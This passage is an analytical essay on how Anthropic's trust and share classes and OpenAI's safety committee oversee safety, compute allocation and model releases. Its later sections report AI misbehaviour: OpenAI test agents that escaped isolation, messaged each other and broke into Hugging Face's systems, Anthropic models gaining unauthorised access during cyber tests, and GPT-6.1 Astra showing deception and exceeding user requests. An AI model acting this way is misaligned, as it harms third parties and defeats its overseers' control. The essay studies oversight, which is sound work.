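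Anthropic's structure is newer. The company described it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, and kept the same classes of shares in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The arrangement is now in force, since the shares began trading on November 19, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

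| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
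| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share also elects the directors whom the trust does not. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. The founders therefore hold this voting power while together owning roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the founders have been members of its holding company for 90 days.

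Fama and Jensen expect people who both manage and control decisions to hold most of the residual claims. The founders hold far fewer, so by this theory someone else should control their decisions. The trust's right to choose most of the directors is meant to provide that control.

The trust's right to choose directors has grown over time. It chose one of five directors at first, and its share was to rise to a majority as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, as Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined them. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 four of the five trustee seats were filled. Besides Bernanke, the trustees were the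 head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist.

The trust can hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board without having a majority of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called loops, describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie, the president, Daniela Amodei, and a director elected by investors. If the board had voted that month on moving a tenth of the company's computing power from products to safety research, with the trust's three directors in favour and the other three against, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. The S-1 gives the trust a majority of the "authorized"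 directors, a number that includes empty seats, so the trust can still lose its majority among sitting directors if it is slow to fill a vacancy.

### What the trust can do between elections

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the S-1 that the trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. In 2023 the company had said only that it did not expect the trust to intervene in these matters, which left room for exceptions. Trustees can still give advice, but one who demanded a larger alignment budget would now be claiming a power that the company has told its investors the trust lacks.

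They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, under the charter before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trust time to talk to its directors, or replace them, before the company acts. A gradual shift of computing power from safety research to products does not resemble any of these actions.

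The trust also has no known right to approve the total of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. That total is about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the company's first amendment to its filing. The need to earn enough to pay for these commitments will constrain the company for years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google therefore has more direct influence over the company's resources than the trust does, even though Google has no ordinary vote and the trust elects most of the board.

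The trust may also have influence through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safeguards to the dangers of its models. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes to it, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The same two executives decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trustees before going ahead. This is close to Fama and Jensen's division of roles, with the trust advising the board on what it ratifies.

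Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then, so the trust's present role may differ from the one described in the 2024 procedure. The policy still affects spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. If a rule requires stronger security or more testing, executives have to find the people and chips for it. Whoever approves such a rule therefore sets a minimum for some kinds of safety spending without voting on a budget. This may be the most practical way for directors who cannot judge individual experiments to influence how resources are allocated, though it works better for safeguards than for open-ended research, because nobody can specify in advance how much research is enough.

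### Who can change or end the trust

Accounts of whether stockholders can override Anthropic's trust go out of date quickly. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported in 2024 that the company's charter contained voting thresholds for such changes. By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

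The stock market listing changed the balance of control again. The trust's share has no expiry date, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, however many shares they buy. Gioino's warning earlier in 2026 about a Wall Street veto therefore looks outdated, as does the idea that the failsafe is the kill switch Fried and Reiter wanted investors to hold.

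If Mowshowitz is right, the people whose plans the board is supposed to approve can together remove the body that chooses most of the board. Under Fama and Jensen's theory, that is a serious weakness. But the founders cannot do it alone, and the employees may not want to. Many joined because of the company's mission, though many also own shares that would lose value if the board slowed the business down.

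Investors judge a reallocation of computing power by its effect on their returns, but employees with a vote would also consider whether their own teams gain or lose chips. A board that moved 30% of the computing power to safety research would please some employees and anger others, and product staff might well outnumber safety researchers. The trust would be safest if it made large changes slowly or when most of the staff already agreed with them.

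Mowshowitz adds that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. Losing the founders' special share would remove the strongest competing source of control, but the trust would still only choose directors, who would still depend on executives for a research plan.

### The rights in one table

The table below combines these provisions with Delaware's default rule. Executives initiate and implement decisions because boards delegate those steps to them, but neither lab's published terms explicitly assign the steps.

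| Right | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | Foundation appoints all of them and can remove them | Trust elects and removes a majority; founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Initiate | Executives; Foundation can request resources for its own work | Executives; trustees can advise |
| Ratify | Company's board; Foundation for the six listed acts; SSC for actions relating to safety and security | Company's board; stockholders on some matters, with 50.1% of votes for the founders |
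| Implement | Executives | Executives |
| Monitor | Company's board; SSC, whose chair may attend every board meeting | Company's board; trust receives notice of certain actions |
| Set a budget or a share of computing power | Company's board, usually on executives' proposal; Foundation decides only what it reasonably needs for its own work | Company's board, usually on executives' proposal; no known right for the trust |

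Unpublished contracts could change some of these entries. At OpenAI, they include one agreement on the SSC's approval right and another on staff and resources. OpenAI must give the first to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish either. The written resolution of September 2024 that set out the SSC's authority also appears to be unpublished. The memorandum says the approval right will be "consistent with current practice", so its scope depends on what the committee was already doing in 2025.

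loops described Anthropic's trust agreement, a voting agreement and an investors' rights agreement as unpublished in early October 2026, and suggested that the first two might be made public through the listing. If the voting agreement bound the trust to choose directors in a certain way, the most important entry in the Anthropic column would be weaker than it looks.

### Insiders and formal procedures

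Fama and Jensen's account of nonprofits suggests that a mission-controlled lab would have few insiders on its board and rely on formal procedures. OpenAI fits this description. Most directors of its company must be independent, although the board itself judges who qualifies. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee do so twice a year.

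This supports the theory less than it first appears to. Fama and Jensen suppose that nonprofits adopt such safeguards to reassure donors, and that those without them do not survive. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and the company accepted many of the present safeguards while two states were deciding whether to object. One could argue that the attorneys general stood in for donors, but safeguards that a regulator demanded are still little evidence of what a lab would choose for itself.

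Anthropic adopted its trust without that kind of pressure. Only two of its seven directors were executives before the listing, but one of them, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board. Because the founders hold most of the general vote, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" that may opt out of the usual rules on independent directors. The trust is therefore the main safeguard against a board full of insiders.

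The trust has mostly chosen directors who have run large organisations. One is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, who according to Anthropic has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may be a fair description of its members, but it understates how relevant Narasimhan's experience is to overseeing resources. Drug companies divide billions among research programmes that mostly fail, so he has probably had more practice than most AI researchers at allocating resources between programmes. He cannot easily judge, however, whether a particular alignment experiment should get the chips it needs.

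Neither state's published terms give OpenAI a body like a faculty senate that reports directly to a university's trustees. Christiano and Kolter could ask OpenAI's researchers what they think of the budget, and would understand the answers. But the researchers would be commenting on their own managers, and neither Christiano nor Kolter has a vote on the company's board.

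## How oversight and allocation have worked at AI labs

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases, but there is no well-documented case at OpenAI or Anthropic of a mission body moving staff or computing power between research programmes. The evidence comes from four kinds of sources, which differ in reliability. Directors and former employees gave sworn testimony in a 2026 trial, where opposing lawyers could question them. Company statements are good evidence of what a company announced, but weaker evidence of its reasons. Journalists can check claims but often rely on unnamed sources, and advocacy groups select facts that support their demands.

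### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team and signed the announcement. Leike said in an interview that the team had about twenty people.

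The promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, so that 20% was 20,000. The team might get 20,000 chips for all four years, or the equivalent of 20,000 chips for one year, spread over four, which is 5,000 at a time. Both readings tie the amount to what the company had in 2023, so if OpenAI later had a million chips, 20,000 would be 2% of them.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise under any interpretation. The company's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using 20%. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike had already written publicly, on resigning that month, that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He ran the team, so he knew what it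 had requested and received, but he was also in a dispute with his employer and gave no numbers. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. By August, Fortune (2024) was reporting a wider exodus of the company's researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Executives seem to have controlled the delivery of computing power throughout. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on Matthew Berman's podcast in 2025 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the product side, decided how to split the company's computing power between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided up the research share, and a small team reassigned chips from day to day. Altman is the only director in Brockman's description. The process in 2023 may have differed, but nothing suggests that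 directors played a larger part in it.

However, Sutskever, one of the two people who announced the pledge, also sat on the board that could have enforced it. In July 2023 he was one of three executives among the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. He lost his seat that November, after the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days.

No public record shows the board voting on the pledge or asking what had happened to it. A director can ask how many chips a team has received without knowing anything about alignment research, and under Fama and Jensen's theory this kind of checking is the board's job. It may be that nobody asked, or that somebody did and accepted the answer that the company still had three years to deliver.

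### A committee for safety, with no compute to give

Eleven days after Leike's statement, OpenAI's board created the SSC. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including the heads of alignment science, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). People who ran the work were therefore helping the board evaluate it. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards.

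That September the committee became independent of management, with Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the recommendations it adopted from the review, which cover governance, security, openness, outside testing and a single framework for approving launches. Under security, OpenAI said it was seeking more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. This is the closest example in the public record of a board committee influencing how the company uses its staff, although the committee may only have endorsed hiring that executives already planned. The published recommendations did not include computing power for alignment research, which Leike had complained about four months earlier.

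According to the same statement, company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact somewhat resembles a faculty senate's reports to university trustees, but management could still influence which representatives attended and what they felt free to say.

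### What directors said under oath

For more than a year, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever delayed anything. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter did answer in May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. In this lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk claimed that its leaders had let the business overshadow the charity and enriched themselves. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal. In the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model and had caused delays many other times by asking for information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

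Kolter's account is the best available evidence of how a mission body works in an AI lab, because he took part in the events he described. But he was also a director of an organisation on trial for neglecting its mission, which gave him a reason to present the committee as active. Outsiders still do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

The informal delays may matter as much as the two formal ones. According to Aghion and Tirole, even an uninformed board can demand proof that a project is harmless, and a committee uses this power when it asks for data before approving a release. Such a request can also move resources, because if the results take, say, 500 chips two weeks to produce, executives must take those chips from other work. The shift would be small and temporary, and the chips would go to testing a finished model instead of to long-term research.

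Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in court that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He said the PBC "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety at the company. The objection is fair if his words are taken literally, because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and one answer is weak evidence of how directors see the whole organisation.

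Taylor's answer is more informative about the Foundation's contractual right to the company's staff and technology. If the Foundation had no safety researchers in May 2026, it had apparently not used this right to start its own safety programme.

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her AGI readiness team. In testimony that NeuronFeed quotes, she said OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization". She also said Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. A board's right to approve releases gives it little control if a business partner can release the model first. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded groups' research. Both accounts could be true, because research can continue with fewer people and less influence.

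David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified in response to questions from Musk's lawyer, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a board, and that it is appropriate to dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. This is close to what Fama and Jensen expect. His criticisms of OpenAI, however, depended on facts the lawyer asked him to assume.

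### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after the trial, OpenAI's oversight faced a harder test. On July 21, 2026, the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own reports and from journalism:

- In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents which should have been isolated were leaving messages for one another, but did not understand the significance.
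- On June 27, responders connected suspicious activity with a particular test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that the company missed. Each time, somebody had to decide whether to keep committing staff time and computing power to a test that was going wrong. Fama and Jensen would leave these decisions to the people running the test. They would expect the board to make sure serious warnings were reported upward, as Delaware law has required since *Caremark*.

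It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May, June or early July. The committee could hardly have known that OpenAI's models were behind the break-in before the company did. The failure therefore started below the board, although a committee that oversees safety practices during development might have asked earlier how staff would report such a problem.

After the incident, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI said it was tightening controls on its infrastructure, even if this slowed research, and regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effect. In both company statements, executives act and the committee hears about it, which is the division of roles the theory predicts. Neither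 statement makes clear whether the committee asked for anything that executives had not already decided to do.

OpenAI's response used a great deal of computing power. In August, the company paused some of the training and testing of a forthcoming model, Astra, because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also promised wider monitoring of models and more alignment research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. By November, the company was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

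These are probably the largest shifts of computing power towards safety that OpenAI has disclosed, and an accident caused them. Public accounts describe them as company decisions, made in a hurry and outside any annual plan. Once the consequences of weak monitoring were obvious, no director had to persuade anyone to change priorities.

Critics focus on the committee's lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support their oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the group's report, raised the issue before the incident, telling O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire staff. The memorandum with California makes the company responsible for supplying staff, although *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, states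 that it requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation may not have asked for more.

The lack of public evidence only weakly supports the charge, since the committee could be borrowing analysts from the company without announcing it. But those analysts would be checking the work of managers who will later decide their promotions. With no staff at all, Kolter would have to base his questions on whatever the company chose to send him.

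In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He brought more technical knowledge, but no known staff came with the appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was encouraged, though, that the committee, the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the matter seriously. He asks outsiders to judge AI developers by results they can verify, but this is hard to do for an unpublished research budget.

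### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, speaking for the company.

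No known public account names the person or body that made the decision. Jain was the spokesperson but may not have made it, because companies often send an expert to explain what someone more senior decided. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI, meaning that no government was involved.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. If OpenAI followed this procedure, executives shelved the model and the SSC reviewed their decision. But the framework mainly concerns models capable of severe harm, and OpenAI was rewriting it at the time, so a model that failed tests for deception might have gone through a different process.

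The committee could have affected the outcome without deciding it. Executives who expected it to refuse the model, or to ask for months of further tests, had a reason to withdraw the model first. Directors in McNulty and Pettigrew's study described this kind of influence, and it is just as hard to verify here. Executives also had plenty of other reasons to withdraw the model. The Hugging Face incident was two months old, California had opened an investigation into it, and a model that deceives its users is both dangerous and a poor product.

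Waiting also had commercial downsides for OpenAI. Jackson points out that the announcement came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for accepting these downsides but argues that no private firm should be making the decision.

OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions and work on the faults that had stopped the release. A failed safety test can therefore change what staff research without a budget vote, because they must fix the faults before the company can sell the model. This research is meant to get the next version through the tests, so a team studying how to control future systems gains nothing from it and might even lose people to it.

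### Anthropic's trust

Much of what outsiders know about the SSC comes from Musk's lawsuit and the aftermath of an accident. No comparable event has revealed how Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works, and Musk's lawyers have not questioned any of its trustees. There is no well-known case in which the trust, or the directors it chose, changed a budget, a research priority or a release. The lack of a known case is much weaker evidence of inaction than it would be for OpenAI, because so few people outside Anthropic have been in a position to learn of one.

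Anthropic's oversight faced a comparable test in the same month as OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It considers OpenAI's incident more serious, partly because an outside contractor had misconfigured Anthropic's tests. The trust's role in Anthropic's response, if any, is not well documented.

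There is also no public description of who assigns chips at Anthropic comparable to Brockman's for OpenAI. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy suggests that trustees learned about releases before they happened, but it does not show how the company divided its computing power between research and products.

### Counting people and chips

Kolter also gave the court the best available figure for safety staff, saying that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's coverage, which appears in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Both that article and Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarise Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's count of safety staff at four labs.

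| Figure | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 people at OpenAI, May 2026 | Teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | Sworn testimony, as journalists reported it |
| About 4.4% of OpenAI's staff | Those 200 people divided by 4,500 employees | Calculation from testimony and secondhand journalism |
| 373 people, or 3.4% of staff, March 2026 | Full-time safety workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with no clear definition | Columnist's count, secondhand |
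| 20% of computing power, 2023 | Promise to one research team, out of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Company statement |
| About 20% extra computing power, 2026 | Monitoring OpenAI's models while they run | Journalism |

Kolter's definition is broad, including people who write OpenAI's rules for model behavior and people who investigate misuse, as well as alignment researchers. The count may also be out of date. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which Kolter counted, shortly before the Hugging Face incident, and that this was the fourth safety team dissolved in about two years. If its members moved to other safety teams, the total may not have changed.

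Olson's count includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, or 85 each on average. That is surprisingly few for two labs with well-known safety programmes, so the count probably uses a narrower definition for them than for OpenAI. The 3.4% figure is therefore unreliable for comparing labs, but it supports Olson's main point, because the share would still be low if the real number were twice as high.

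In March, OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees by the end of the year, mostly by hiring for products, engineering, research and sales. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share of employees would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. No one would have to be dismissed for this to happen, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have no decision to refuse.

A team's share of staff is also a poor guide to its share of computing power. A team with 4% of the staff might use 1% or 20% of the chips, depending on whether it experiments on small models or the largest ones. Neither lab appears to publish how much of its computing power goes to safety research. The two 20% figures in the table are unrelated, so they are not evidence that OpenAI eventually kept its 2023 promise. Monitoring detects bad behaviour in existing models, and a lab could devote 20% of its chips to it while doing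 no research on how to prevent such behaviour in future models.

### Why directors seem to leave research alone

Fama and Jensen's separation of roles explains much of this record. The SSC asked for delays and data, executives chose and ran the research, and Taylor described a similar division in court as if it were obvious. The theory explains the Superalignment pledge less well, because a public promise of a fixed quantity is among the easiest things in a lab for a board to monitor.

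Lack of information explains the Hugging Face incident better than it explains the pledge. In the incident, the warnings never reached people who understood them. But Sutskever was on the board for the first four months of the pledge and presumably knew what his own team was getting. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 may have known less about the company than its chief scientist did, however, since they complained that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

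Christiano's appointment partly tests these two explanations. If ignorance was the main obstacle, a committee that includes him should start asking how computing power is divided, as well as about individual releases. If the obstacle is the division of roles, the committee will still ask only about releases and safeguards, though its questions will be better.

Leike and Campbell both blamed commercial pressure, which they had seen from inside OpenAI. OpenAI had also closed both their teams, which may have affected their views. Commercial pressure alone would have led OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra before its conference, but a company that has just had a public accident can lose money by releasing a bad model. It loses almost nothing in the short run by denying a research team resources, so commercial pressure may restrain releases and still hold back long-term research. Directors face this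 pressure too. *Not For Private Gain* counts six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that one director, Adam D'Angelo, holds equity in the chip company Cerebras, as do Altman and Brockman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with the states. Fama and Jensen would want directors without such stakes to decide on a contract like that.

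The remaining possibility is that directors and executives agree, so the directors have nothing to correct. Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back fits this, as does Christiano's remark about the company's leaders. Agreement would also be unsurprising because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board. But a request to hold a model for a few weeks only mildly tests whether the two groups want the same things. A request to give alignment research a fifth of the chips for four years would be a much harder test, and OpenAI's executives reportedly did not meet that request when it came from their own researchers.

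OpenAI's board in 2023 is the strongest evidence that agreement between boards and executives is not the whole explanation. It disagreed with its chief executive seriously enough to dismiss him, and it had the legal power to order that the Superalignment team get its chips, but no known account describes it trying to. This suggests that the board and executives had separate roles or that the board lacked information, though the evidence does not strongly favour either explanation. Commercial pressure probably best explains how executives used the freedom this gave them.

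All of this relies to some extent on silence, which can mislead. When Kolter refused to answer a question in a November 2025 interview, an outsider could have concluded that the committee had never delayed a model. Six months later he testified that it had done so twice. Both delays may have come after the interview, but if either came before it, the outsider would have been wrong.

Hearing nothing about a change is stronger evidence that it didn't happen when the news would probably have got out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab's board changed safety research's share of computing power last year. Hearing nothing would lower that chance to about 9% if nine in ten such changes became public, but only to about 47% if one in ten did. Release delays are closer to the first case, because customers notice when a model is late and reporters ask why. Changes in the research budget are closer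 to the second, because they appear only in internal plans and the people who know about them have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

Silence is therefore moderately good evidence that mission bodies have not openly blocked many important releases, but very weak evidence about what directors have said or done about research budgets. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the SSC used its authority, what staff and technology it received, and how the company interprets "safety and security". The answers would help outsiders understand the SSC's role in releases. To learn whether directors have changed how a lab divides its computing power, outsiders would need to see both the plan executives first proposed and the one the board approved.
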